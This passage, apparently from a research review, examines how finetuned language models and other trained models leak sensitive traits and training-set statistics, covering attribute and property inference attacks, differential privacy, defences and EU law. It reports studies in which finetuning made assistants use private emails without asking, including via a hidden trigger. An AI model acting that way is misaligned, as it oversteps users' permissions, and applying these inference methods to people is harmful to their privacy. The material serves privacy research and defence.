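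Part of that gap may be due to a weak imputer, though. It was a neural network, which is a poor tool for learning from 50 examples, and its precision of 0.24 is worse than random picking. In a second dataset, from the US census, imputation got 55 of 100 names right with 50 records but only 25 with 500 records, and more data shouldn't make a sensible method so much worse. A simpler statistical method might have narrowed the white-box attack's lead.

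### Why leaving people out didn't protect them

If the model exposed patients' ethnicity because it had memorised their records, removing those records from the training data should have protected them. Jayaraman and Evans tested this on the patients whom the model exposed most, about 39 on average. These were Hispanic patients whom imputation would have classed as non-Hispanic, although the model's neurons strongly indicated that they were Hispanic.

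The researchers deleted those records and trained the network again. About 23 of the 39 patients were still exposed, and 11 others had become exposed, so the total fell only from 39 to 34. Some of the change in who was exposed is probably chance, because retraining on identical data would also change the neurons somewhat.

Differential privacy is a more systematic defence. It adds noise during training so that no single record can have much effect on the finished model. Formally, if $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ in one record, the training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ must satisfy

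$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in O] + \delta$$

for every set $O$ of possible models. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection. Jayaraman and Evans used $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, so including a patient's record could make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions.

The noise cut the model's accuracy at its intended task, predicting procedures for new patients, from 46 to 30 percent. But it barely changed the precision of the combined white-box attack, which was 0.62, 0.57 and 0.52 with 5,000, 500 and 50 known records. In the census data, the noise even seemed to strengthen the link between the neurons and the sensitive trait.

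This is consistent with the guarantee of differential privacy, which is that an attacker will learn about as much about a patient from a model trained without her record as from one trained with it. The attacker may still learn a great deal in both cases, because the correlations come from thousands of other patients. With the noise added, the neurons alone gave a precision of 0.49 for patients in the training data and 0.48 for patients outside it.

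The noise would stop the inference only if it hid the correlation between ethnicity and the rest of the record across the whole population. That correlation may be what makes the model useful. A patient can't prevent the inference by withholding her data, since the model can learn the pattern from other patients' data.

Some privacy researchers regard such inferences as ordinary science rather than a leak. A study that links smoking to cancer, for example, reveals something about every smoker, including those who refused to take part. Jayaraman and Evans accept this where the correlations are already public, because an attacker could then impute the trait without the model. Where they aren't public, releasing the model gives the attacker something new. This distinction seems right, and it makes the comparison with imputation more useful than asking whether a person was in the training data.

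### What carries over to language models

The limits of differential privacy don't depend on the type of model. If a forum finetunes a language model with differential privacy, the noise limits what the model can reveal because of one member's posts, provided that the guarantee covers all of a member's posts together. The noise doesn't stop the model from learning how members with certain jobs and hobbies tend to vote, or from applying that to somebody who left the forum years ago. Bogen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model reveals a person's health from similar people's data.

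The numbers may not carry over to finetuned language models, because Jayaraman and Evans studied networks with two hidden layers and tables with about a dozen columns. Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on a finetuned language model, which would mean testing imputation, queries and internal activity on people both inside and outside the finetuning data.

The imputer would also be much stronger, because anyone can download a pretrained model that has already learned a good deal about how age, job and home town relate to politics or diet. A fair test therefore compares the finetuned model with its base model, with the same facts about the person in both prompts. For a group that pretraining covers well, the finetuned model might improve guesses as little as the hospital model did for an attacker with 5,000 records, but it might help much more with the patients of one small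 clinic.

There is indirect evidence that looking inside a language model would help an attacker. Jahanparast and colleagues estimated group opinions far better from models' internal activity than from the models' answers, but they did not estimate individuals' opinions.

Language models also memorise more than the hospital network seems to have, so being in the training data can put a person at extra risk. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that finetuning without any genuine private records can make personal facts from earlier training easier to elicit. The increase was 6 to 21 percentage points across six models, while a matched model that had never seen the facts showed no increase.

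That is recall, and it creates a problem for the tests described earlier. Suppose a finetuned model can answer a question about a person that its base model couldn't, although the finetuning data never mentions the answer. Finetuning may only have made an old memory accessible again, so the correct answer doesn't show that the model inferred it. For facts about individuals, a poor answer from the base model is therefore weak evidence that pretraining didn't supply the fact. It is safer to test on people whose details can't have been in pretraining.

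### How many of the people flagged are wrong

If a trait is rare, even a good predictor can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a model checks 10,000 people for a trait, and it flags 90 percent of those who have it and clears 90 percent of those who don't. The table shows the results for three base rates. The last two are the shares of Asian people in the census data and Hispanic people in the hospital data.

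| People with the trait | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 990 | 92% |
| 600 (6%) | 540 | 940 | 64% |
| 2,800 (28%) | 2,520 | 720 | 22% |

The predictor is 90 percent accurate in every row. When the trait is rare, the people without it are so numerous that a tenth of them outnumber everyone who has it. In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of people with the trait whom the model flags, and $f$ the share of people without it whom the model also flags, the precision is

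$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If 1 percent of people have the trait and $s$ is still 90 percent, the model would have to avoid flagging about 99.1 percent of the people without the trait for half of its flags to be right.

The same calculation applies to the mask result. Half of the users in Loh and colleagues' sample opposed masks, and about 90 percent of GPT-4o's "opponent" labels were correct. If it made errors at the same rates in a population where only 6 percent opposed masks, about 36 percent of those "opponent" labels would be correct. Researchers often test on roughly balanced samples, which makes a predictor look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use.

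A low base rate doesn't protect people from an attacker who can rank them well, because the attacker can avoid many false alarms by naming only the surest cases. In the census data, imputation from 5,000 records was right about 91 of the 100 candidates it ranked most likely to be Asian, even though only 6 percent of all candidates were. An attacker who named only those 100 would miss about 500 of the 600 Asian candidates but would still expose the 91.

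The obvious way to rank a language model's guesses is by its stated confidence, but how well that works depends on the task. In Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 was right about the author 87 percent of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25 percent. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a case that ran against the stereotype, in which six frontier models misjudged the writer's age and their stated confidence was unreliable. A model can therefore be confidently wrong about a person who doesn't fit the usual pattern.

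## Reading the makeup of a training set from the finished model

Property inference estimates a statistic of a training set, such as the share of women among its patients. It is a good check on polling a finetuned model because researchers can set the true share before training.

Huang and colleagues did this in a test they call PropInfer. They took online conversations between patients and doctors from a public dataset, ChatDoctor, and had GPT-4o label each patient's gender. Then they drew sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30, 50 or 70 percent of the patients were women, with three sets at each percentage. On every set, they finetuned two copies each of three open models, Llama-1, Pythia and Llama-3. One copy trained on whole conversations, and the other trained only on the doctors' answers, given the patients' questions.

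### Counting texts and counting words

The simpler method is to sample texts from the model and count. The attacker enters an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and calculates the share of women among the patients the model invents. The attacker only needs to be able to query the model. For Llama-3 trained on whole conversations, 500 generated texts were enough to bring the error below two percentage points.

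The other method compares word frequencies and requires more knowledge. The attacker has to know the base model and how its owner finetuned it, and needs similar conversations to train on. The attacker finetunes a few dozen reference models on sets with known shares of women, from 20 to 80 percent, and records how often each word appears in the models' texts. A program then learns to predict the share from these frequencies and estimates it for the model under attack.

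A single word shows why this can work. Suppose the word appears in a fraction $a$ of women's conversations and a fraction $b$ of men's. If the share of women is $r$, the word appears in a fraction $\mu$ of all conversations, where

$$\mu = ra + (1-r)b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{\mu - b}{a - b}.$$

Suppose "ovaries" appears in 4 percent of women's conversations, none of men's, and 2 percent of the model's texts. Then half of the patients were women. A word that appeared in 21 percent of women's conversations and 20 percent of men's would be almost useless, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in $\mu$ would shift the estimate by 10 percentage points. The formula also assumes that the attacker's patients write like the owner's. Huang and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both groups from the same source.

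### Whole conversations and answers alone

The table gives the average error in percentage points for each true share of women. The last row, which is not from the paper, shows the error an attacker would get by always guessing 50 percent.

| Model and training text | Sampling: 30 / 50 / 70% women | Word frequencies: 30 / 50 / 70% women |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, whole conversations | 0.6 / 1.3 / 1.3 | 2.5 / 3.3 / 5.8 |
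| Llama-1, whole conversations | 1.7 / 2.6 / 3.3 | 3.4 / 0 / 6.6 |
| Pythia, whole conversations | 3.6 / 5.6 / 2.2 | 3.3 / 3.3 / 6.7 |
| Llama-3, answers only | 23.6 / 5.8 / 14.0 | 8.3 / 7.3 / 10.7 |
| Llama-1, answers only | 36.5 / 15.5 / 1.5 | 11.4 / 7.3 / 6.9 |
| Pythia, answers only | 46.8 / 23.5 / 10.3 | 22.0 / 8.0 / 9.3 |
| Always guessing 50% | 20 / 0 / 20 | 20 / 0 / 20 |

Models trained on whole conversations closely reproduced the share of women in their training data. Sampling was usually the better method, and with Llama-3 it was off by about one percentage point.

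When models were trained on answers alone, sampling did worse on average than always guessing 50 percent. Patients mostly reveal their gender in their own messages, and this kind of training doesn't teach the model to write patient messages. When the attacker makes it write such a message, it has to rely largely on pretraining. Before finetuning, 63 percent of the patients that Llama-3 invented were women, compared with 64 percent for Llama-1 and 68 percent for Pythia. Huang and colleagues suggest that these shares bias the estimates towards them.

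The suggestion fits Llama-1 well. If finetuning had changed nothing, its errors would have been about 34, 14 and 6 points, fairly close to the actual ones. It fits Llama-3 less well. Llama-3's error at 30 percent implies an estimate of about 54 percent, which is closer to its original share of 63 percent than to the correct answer. But at 70 percent its error was 14 points, and repeating its original share would have given an error of only 7. So the base model's share explains part of the error, and finetuning on the answers must have also shifted the invented patients in some other way.

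The attacker could recover some of the lost information from word frequencies. After answers-only training, the average error of this method was about 9 points for both Llama models, compared with 13 for always guessing 50 percent. For Pythia it was also 13. The method also depended on knowing the base model. When the attacker used Llama-3 as the reference for a Llama-1 model trained on answers, the errors at 30 and 70 percent were 20.2 and 20.0 points, about the same as guessing 50 percent.

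Varying the share of women was essential. Women made up 64.5 percent of the patients in all the conversations with a gender label, and 64.2 percent of the patients that untuned Llama-1 invented. If the researchers had tested only the dataset's natural mix, a model with no finetuning would have seemed to reveal its makeup almost perfectly.

### Three diagnoses

Huang and colleagues also finetuned models on 50,000 conversations and estimated how many were about mental disorders, digestive disorders and childbirth (which included pregnancy and infertility). In this experiment, they ran the same sampling on models that had not been finetuned. The table shows the results for Llama-3.

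| | Mental disorders | Digestive disorders | Childbirth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 5.1% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| Share from the untuned model | 1.7% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| Error, untuned | 3.5 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Error, trained on answers only | 1.4 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Error, trained on whole conversations | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Training on answers works better here than it did for gender, probably because doctors discuss the diagnosis in their replies. The result for childbirth is weak. Even after training on whole conversations, only about 6 percent of Llama-3's texts were about childbirth, a little over half the true share.

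The researchers suspect that safety training discouraged the models from writing about pregnancy and abortion. That can't be the whole explanation, because untuned Llama-1 and Pythia also wrote about childbirth less than 1 percent of the time, and neither had been trained as a chatbot. The size of the untuned model's error seems to matter more than the subject. Training on whole conversations removed 56 percent of that error for childbirth and 61 percent for digestive disorders, but the error for childbirth was much larger to begin with.

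Finetuned Pythia was within 2 points of the true share of mental disorders, but so was untuned Pythia, so this result is not evidence that finetuning helped.

The true share of patients with each diagnosis was a single number, so a lucky guess could also be mistaken for knowledge. When the researchers asked finetuned Llama-1 directly what percentage of patients had digestive disorders, its answer was within 0.2 percentage points of the true figure, but its answer for childbirth was off by 9 points.

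### The mixture behind a pretrained model

Similar arithmetic can estimate what went into pretraining. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) sampled text from open models whose training mixtures are public, sorted it by type with a classifier and corrected for the classifier's known errors. They measured the overlap between the estimated and true mixtures, where 100 percent is a perfect match. With six broad types, such as web pages, computer code and books, the overlap was 94 to 95 percent for three of the four models in the main test and 79 percent for the fourth. It fell to 62 to 66 percent with 17 types, and to 30 percent with 87 programming languages.

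The high figures are less impressive than they look, because most pretraining text comes from the web. For OLMo-2, whose mixture was 95.5 percent web pages, the method's overlap was 89 percent, while a guess of "all web pages" would have scored 95.5 percent. Estimates of the small shares were often badly wrong. Books made up 12.6 percent of OLMo-3's data, but the method estimated 3.4 percent. Luo and colleagues add that later training as a chatbot can distort the estimates.

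### Would deleting the labels hide the share?

For models trained on whole conversations, the most informative words were mostly obvious, such as "female", "she" and "his". For Llama-1 trained on answers, they were "female", "ovaries", "spotting", "scanty" and, oddly, "reluctant". For Llama-3 trained on answers, they included "cigarette" and "smoke", which became rarer as the share of women rose.

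Chance probably contributed to some of these choices. A rough calculation with about 35 reference models and tens of thousands of candidate words puts the best correlation from chance alone at around 0.6 or 0.7. The words selected after answers-only training had correlations of 0.73 to 0.85. The word "football" on Pythia's list could be a real clue or a coincidence.

But the formula also works with words like "ovaries", not only "female". If a clinic deleted every "female", "she" and "his" before finetuning, an attacker could probably still estimate the share of women, though less accurately. This is an inference, because Huang and colleagues deleted no such words. They also selected conversations that contained words like "daughter" and "pregnant", which made gender unusually easy to detect.

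Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020) did remove the attribute, though not from a finetuned chatbot's data. In *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, they trained small models on tables of census, health and crime data and on a network of Amazon products. They then tried to tell whether the sensitive attribute was split one third to two thirds or the other way round, where random guessing would be right half the time. They were right in 61 to 98 percent of cases when the attribute was in the training data and in 59 to 96 percent when it was left out. In the census data, removing gender lowered their accuracy only from 83 to 81 percent.

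Their success mostly fell to about chance when they planted an artificial attribute that was correlated with a few other columns but not with what the model had to predict. A language model trained on whole conversations has to predict every word, so most proxies for an attribute are relevant to its task. Training on answers alone is closer to the artificial case, which may be why the share of women was harder to infer from models trained that way.

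Removing explicit words from text can also look more effective than it is. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) deleted 20 gendered words from patients' notes and trained a classifier to guess each patient's gender. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.94 to −0.06 after one pass through the data, but was back up to 0.88 after ten. In a larger collection of hospital notes, they had to remove the words behind about 80 percent of the measured difference between women's and men's notes before gender became unguessable. At that point, classifiers could still predict most diagnoses with some success.

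Those classifiers read the original notes, whereas someone attacking a language model sees only what the model writes. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) provides some evidence that model-written text still contains the clues. In clinical summaries written by language models, a simple word-count classifier predicted patients' race better than chance, although the summaries rarely mentioned it. The likely clues were other illnesses, medications and social history. Estimating a group's share of the training set should need even weaker clues than predicting one patient's race, because small differences add up over thousands of texts.

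### Hiding the share

The most direct defence is subsampling. The owner discards records until the share matches some harmless public figure, then finetunes on the rest. This keeps the true share out of the training data, but it wastes data. For example, balancing a set with 30 percent women means discarding 40 percent of the records. Subsampling also can't protect a model already in service unless the owner retrains it. *QuanText* (2026) proposes another defence that acts on the text before release and needs no training.

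Changing the temperature takes almost no effort but protects poorly. In Huang and colleagues' test on Llama-3, lowering it to 0.5 changed the estimates for training sets with 30, 50 and 70 percent women to 20, 45 and 87 percent. Raising it to 3.5 gave 46, 57 and 69 percent. The estimates are wrong but still in the right order, so an attacker who knew the setting could test reference models at the same temperature and correct for it. The defence fails completely if users can choose the temperature.

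In June 2026, the same team proposed training the finished model towards a chosen ratio. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) adapts two standard methods for shaping a chatbot's behaviour, neither of which needs the original training data. In both, the model first writes texts, which are then labelled. If too few are about women, direct preference optimisation (DPO) pairs texts about women with texts about men and trains the model to prefer those about women. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) rewards texts that would bring the ratio closer to the target, and generates new texts after each update.

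The team set the target at 50 percent women for Llama-1 models trained on whole ChatDoctor conversations. They also tested a Qwen2.5 model finetuned on medical calculations, where the secret was how many problems used a certain kidney formula. The table gives the attacker's error in estimating the share of women (a larger error means better protection) and the Qwen2.5 model's accuracy at calculations.

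| Defence | Sampling error | Word-frequency error | Accuracy at calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 37.4% |
| Subsampling | 13.9 | 13.4 | 34.9% |
| Changed temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 30.9% |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 36.8% |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 37.0% |
| Always guessing 50% | 13.0 | 13.0 | – |

DPO and GRPO stopped the sampling attack and barely affected the calculations. However, neither dataset gives convincing evidence of both protection and preserved usefulness. The attack on the calculation model hardly worked even before these methods were applied, with an average error of 1.0 points compared with 1.3 for a fixed guess. The attack did work on the medical conversations, but there the untuned model scored slightly higher than the finetuned one on the team's measure of quality (0.846 against 0.841). Since that measure didn't detect a benefit from finetuning, it probably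 can't detect the loss of that benefit either.

The word-frequency attack still did considerably better than guessing after DPO and GRPO, whereas subsampling stopped it. The new defences train the model to write about women half the time, but they don't directly control which words it uses. On prompts that the defence hadn't trained on, the frequency of "her" still correlated at 0.9 or higher with the true share of women. On these prompts, the sampling error averaged 11.7 points after DPO and 7.6 after GRPO, compared with 4.2 for the undefended model.

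A large error doesn't always mean good protection. After DPO, "his" became *more* common as the true share of women rose, with a correlation of 0.54. The defence had overcorrected, and an attacker who noticed could invert the relationship to estimate the share. They might discover the reversal by putting the reference models through the same defence, but the team didn't test this.

The owner also has to decide in advance which statistics to hide. The team hid statistics on two diagnoses at once, but a dataset has many other properties, and hiding the share of women doesn't necessarily hide the share of smokers.

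These defences also matter when polling a finetuned model, because they show that later training can change the share seen in its answers without changing the data it originally learned from. If a company has trained its chatbot to give balanced answers, a count of those answers may reflect the company's target instead of the group's views.

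## What this means for privacy, misuse and protection

Asking a model what people eat, even just whether they want vegetarian options, can reveal things they would rather keep private. Someone who avoids pork and fasts until sunset for one month of the year is probably Muslim, and someone who asks every restaurant about gluten may have coeliac disease. Vegetarianism is a weaker sign, since people give up meat for religion, health, animals, the climate or the price, but it still makes some religions more likely. A forum that deletes every post about religion but keeps the recipes can therefore still reveal its members' religion.

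### Food tweets, diabetes and votes

Researchers were drawing conclusions from what people say about food long before chatbots. In *Analyzing the Language of Food on Social Media*, Fried, Surdeanu and colleagues (2014) collected about 3.5 million tweets with hashtags such as #dinner and #brunch, and matched about 560,000 of them to a US state. They removed place names and pooled each state's tweets. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a state was above or below the national median for overweight adults, diagnosed diabetes and Democratic votes. For each prediction, they trained on the other 50 states, counting Washington, D.C. as a state.

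The table shows how many of the 51 the classifier got right. Topics are clusters of words that tend to appear together, such as "chicken", "fried" and "beans".

| Text used | Overweight | Diabetes | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the more common label) | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| All words | 39 | 33 | 34 |
| All words and topics | 41 | 33 | 35 |
| Hashtags only | 37 | 35 | 31 |
| Food words only | 36 | 31 | 35 |
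| Food words and topics | 35 | 31 | 37 |

Food words and topics were enough to classify the politics of 37 states. Diabetes was harder to predict, and the best result from eight versions of the classifier fell just short of statistical significance. Fried and colleagues still conclude that the language of food can predict all three measures.

These predictions are also about states. Diagnosed diabetes ranged from 7 percent of adults in Alaska to 13 percent in West Virginia, so even in West Virginia most adults don't have it. Later work made predictions about individuals. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) cites medical researchers at the University of Pennsylvania who predicted whether social media users had depression, psychosis, diabetes or high blood pressure. A current language model can guess such conditions from one person's posts without any special training.

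### Does an inference about an outsider violate her privacy?

Suppose a woman has never joined a hiking forum, but a model finetuned on that forum helps somebody guess that she is Hindu. The forum had no data about her to leak, and privacy researchers disagree about whether anyone has violated her privacy.

The clearest case for "no" comes from a dispute over the US census. In 2021 the Census Bureau was preparing to add noise to its published tables to satisfy differential privacy. Kenny and colleagues used a trial version of the tables, along with names and addresses, to predict the race of about 5.8 million voters in North Carolina. The predictions seemed as accurate as those based on the 2010 census, and they concluded that the noise may not protect everyone.

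Ten specialists replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). In their version of the smoking example, scientists established the link with cancer before Mr. S., a 40-year-old smoker, was born, so they can't have violated his privacy. Bun and colleagues think predicting ethnicity from a surname and a neighbourhood works the same way. The prediction relies on a pattern in the population and changes if the person moves or changes her name.

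The argument depends on which two situations we compare. Let $t$ be a person's trait, $x$ what a guesser already knows about her, $R$ a published table or model, and $R_{-i}$ the same thing built without her record. Two differences could measure her loss of privacy:

$$\underbrace{\Pr[t \mid x, R] - \Pr[t \mid x]}_{\text{what the release adds}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\Pr[t \mid x, R] - \Pr[t \mid x, R_{-i}]}_{\text{what her record adds}}$$

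Bun and colleagues in effect count only what a person's record adds. That is zero for the woman who never joined the forum, because $R$ and $R_{-i}$ are the same model. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the main objection to counting what the release adds instead. Everything anyone learns from a release would then be a violation, including that smoking causes cancer.

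Jayaraman and Evans count what a release adds as a privacy risk if the pattern wasn't already public. They cite Graham Cormode, who argued that a model creates a privacy risk if it makes guesses about a person more accurate, whether or not her record was in the training data. The link between smoking and cancer is already public, but hardly anybody knows which remarks about boots and weather go with which religion until someone trains a model to find out.

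Mühlhoff objects even if the pattern is common knowledge. He defines a violation of *predictive privacy* as predicting personal information about a person or group without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. His main example is Facebook, which had more than two billion users when he wrote. Even if only a small percentage of them state their sexual orientation, the company has several million examples from which it could train a model to guess everyone else's. People who share such information because they think they have nothing to hide therefore make it harder for others to keep theirs private. He concludes that a right to control one's own data isn't enough, and that groups and society as a whole need rights over data too.

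Mühlhoff also uses the smoking example. Bun and colleagues argue that a prediction describes the population, so it takes nothing from Mr. S. Mühlhoff agrees that the pattern belongs to the population, but concludes that statistics doesn't justify applying it to one smoker. He calls the step from population to person the *prediction gap* and describes it as a bet.

This goes too far as a point about statistics. If all we know about a man is that he smokes, it's reasonable to give him a higher probability of cancer than a non-smoker. But an insurer or employer isn't justified in treating that higher probability as a certainty.

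The definition is also very broad. Taken literally, it covers a waiter who guesses that a customer is vegetarian and doesn't mention the steak. Elsewhere Mühlhoff limits it to predictions based on many other people's data. That would exclude the waiter, but probably not a doctor who looks up a patient's risk in a table without asking first.

I think each side is right about a different promise. A census bureau can promise people that taking part will hardly change what others can infer about them, and Bun and colleagues are right that differential privacy lets it keep this promise. But the promise doesn't help a woman whose landlord infers her religion from her surname. One could call the landlord's behaviour discrimination rather than a privacy violation, but that works less well for a woman whose family learns from a model's correct guess that she is gay. She has lost control of a secret,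 and it makes no difference to her whose data the guess came from.

In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff calls differential privacy and predictive privacy "antagonists". This is partly right, since a company that can reassure its contributors will probably get more data to predict with. But a company can protect its contributors' records and also decline to make predictions about individuals.

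### Harm to a whole group

A finetuned model can harm a group even if no one uses it to guess about a named person. If a newspaper reports a model's estimate that most members of a mosque's forum hold some unpopular view, the report can harm every member, including those who don't hold that view and those who deleted their posts.

Writers on *group privacy* ask whether groups should have their own rights against this kind of profiling. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Group Privacy in the age of Big Data* presents a volume of essays that examines how far the law already grants groups such rights. Mühlhoff's predictive privacy overlaps with this, but it can be violated by profiling just one person, rightly or wrongly.

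Differential privacy offers a group little protection. In its simplest form, without the allowance $\delta$, it limits the factor by which one member's record can change a probability to $e^{\varepsilon}$, but for $k$ members together the limit is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is a change of about 1 percent for one member and a factor of about 22,000 for 1,000 members. A forum could lower $\varepsilon$ until the guarantee covered all its members at once, but the model would then learn almost nothing about the forum, which would defeat the purpose of finetuning.

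Getting a group's consent is also difficult. Members may disagree, and a hiking forum usually has nobody who can speak for all of them. Some people, such as vegetarians who post about boots, have no reason to think of themselves as a group that somebody might want to poll.

### What companies have done and what others might do

Companies have made predictions like these for years, mostly without language models. Mühlhoff recounts that in 2011 an American supermarket chain could identify pregnant customers from their loyalty card purchases. He also cites research according to which Facebook identified emotionally vulnerable teenagers to target them with particular advertisements. Facebook has said that it can also recognise potentially suicidal users from their posts, and many people would welcome this use of the same kind of inference.

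A finetuned model would make it easier to target people who withheld their data. A campaign could train on the posts of people who stayed on a forum, then use the model to guess which messages would work on those who left, without needing the posts they deleted. This goes further than what the supermarket did, since its customers had handed over their shopping lists.

Feldman and colleagues warned against using their method in policing and hiring, though they reported no cases of such use. But police and employers increasingly use algorithms to assess people, so adding a polled language model wouldn't be a big change.

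Mühlhoff adds that an employer can discriminate without asking about a sensitive trait. If software ranks applicants by information that correlates with pregnancy, it may rank pregnant applicants lower even if no field in the database mentions pregnancy. Finetuned models would also be a poor basis for such decisions. In Zhao and colleagues' test on Hacker News, the model finetuned on members' comments predicted their positions only slightly better than chance.

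A model can generate a thousand posts in a community's voice within hours, and someone could present them as the community's own opinions, as a lobbyist might in a public consultation. An honest researcher could accidentally do something similar by publishing "what hikers think" without asking any hikers.

Survey answers generated by a finetuned model might look more convincing than real ones because they would contain less disagreement. For example, publishing the unanimous answers about wife-beating from Ziaei's finetuned model as African public opinion would leave out the people who would answer differently, whom a campaign against domestic violence needs to reach.

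### Harmless-looking training data

Somebody could also deliberately change a model's views with finetuning data that looks innocent. Graham and colleagues showed that finetuning on 62 answers about business and finance can shift GPT-4.1's politics, though mixing in generic data weakened such shifts. A reviewer who searched those answers for statements about crime or immigration would find nothing to object to.

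In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found an effect that bears more directly on privacy. They generated pairs of answers to 3,000 office requests, such as scheduling a meeting. The assistant searched the user's emails and files without asking in one answer, and asked first in the other. Both answers solved the task equally well, and neither disclosed anything inappropriate.

The researchers finetuned models on one version or the other and tested them on 493 unrelated scenarios about sharing sensitive information. Training on the version without the question reduced accuracy by an average of 70 percent relative to the original models, and by up to 98 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Training on the version with the question changed accuracy by less than 1.5 percent.

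That contrast isn't very surprising, because the examples rewarded the assistant for using private information without permission. The results with ordinary datasets are more worrying. The table shows how much accuracy fell after training on 3,000 examples from each.

| Finetuning data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| Customer support | 17.1% | 18.9% |

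Finetuning on school maths problems had almost no effect, so finetuning itself wasn't the cause. After training on the conversations, the models' scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2 percent, and their general knowledge did not noticeably decline. A company that ran only the usual safety tests would not have noticed a problem.

The effect arose by accident from the training data. But Goel and colleagues also made it depend on a hidden trigger, which suggests that an attacker could plant it deliberately. They tested information that the model already had, such as a user's emails. A chatbot that no longer protects such information would presumably also fail to protect what it infers.

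### When the guess is wrong

A wrong prediction can do as much damage as a right one. For example, an insurer might raise a customer's premium because a model wrongly predicts that she has diabetes. Mühlhoff therefore counts a prediction as a violation whether or not it is accurate. He criticises Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed "right to reasonable inferences" because it would still let companies use well-founded predictions.

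Making the model more accurate reduces the number of people it wrongly flags, but can increase the number whose secrets it exposes. In the earlier example of a trait that 100 people in 10,000 have, a model that was 90 percent accurate exposed 90 of the 100 and wrongly flagged 990 others. At 99 percent, it would wrongly flag 99 people and expose 99 of the 100. The more accurate model would be more likely to pass a rule that only required accuracy, even though it reveals more secrets.

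Wrong predictions are also hard to correct. A person can dispute a false entry in a file she knows about, but companies rarely tell people what they have predicted about them. Even if she finds out, she may have to reveal the truth to correct the error. If a program wrongly marked a job applicant as pregnant, for example, she would have to discuss pregnancy with the employer.

### European law on indirect signs

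Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice apply these rules to data from which someone could infer a sensitive trait.

The 2022 case, C-184/20, concerned the head of a publicly funded institution in Lithuania. Lithuanian law required such people to declare their private interests, including details about a spouse or partner, and the authorities published part of the declaration online. In *Arrêt de la Cour dans l'affaire C-184/20* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that this publication broke EU law. The ruling matters for inference because, as Crowell & Moring's *Processing of Personal Data That May Indirectly Reveal Sensitive Information* explains, a partner's name isn't sensitive in itself but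 can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules apply.

A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because customers had no guaranteed chance to consent to the use of their health data. Customers entered a name, a delivery address and details of the medicine. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that these details are health data, even for medicines that need no prescription, because they link a person to a medicine and to what it treats. The seller therefore needs explicit consent.

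The strict rules can apply even when the medicine is only probably for the customer and she might be buying it for someone else. This brings the law closer to Mühlhoff's view, because the rules can cover a link that turns out to be false.

If data become sensitive whenever somebody can deduce a sensitive trait from them, better models will make more data sensitive. A takeaway order or a remark about tea can suggest a person's religion. But both court cases involved fairly direct links, from a partner's name to sexual orientation and from a medicine to an illness. They don't settle whether a court would treat a hiker's posts about boots the same way.

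The law firm Van Bael & Bellis writes in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that companies can't rely on deleting the sensitive fields. They may also need to check whether their systems use proxies for those fields, which the firm thinks will be especially hard to eliminate from machine learning. The experiments with filtered data support this advice, since an attribute often remained predictable after researchers removed it.

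Mühlhoff, who wrote between the two rulings, sees a gap that neither closes. The GDPR protects identifiable people, and he argues that it doesn't restrict the use of anonymised data or of the predictive models that companies build from it. A company could then train a model on anonymous posts and face the strict rules only when it applied the model to a particular customer. A poll of an entire forum would probably fall outside those rules if neither the training data nor the answers identified anyone.

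The 2024 ruling may make the GDPR easier to enforce, because it allows EU countries to let a company's competitors sue over breaches, in addition to actions by regulators and the people affected. This could matter a good deal for inferred traits, since customers seldom know what a company has guessed about them, but a competitor may know how the guesses are made.

### Deleting a subject and its proxies

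Deleting a subject from finetuning data leaves its proxies behind, so a cautious owner might delete those too. This removes more information about the subject, but it doesn't remove what the base model already learned, and it can make the model less useful.

Suppose a clinic wants a model to predict anaemia from patients' notes without revealing who is vegetarian. In this invented example, anaemia affects 30 percent of the vegetarian patients and 10 percent of the others. The clinic removes every proxy, so that the remaining text $x'$ contains no information about diet. The model's prediction $\hat y(x')$ must then have the same average in both groups:

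$$\mathbb{E}[\hat y(x') \mid \text{vegetarian}] = \mathbb{E}[\hat y(x') \mid \text{not vegetarian}].$$

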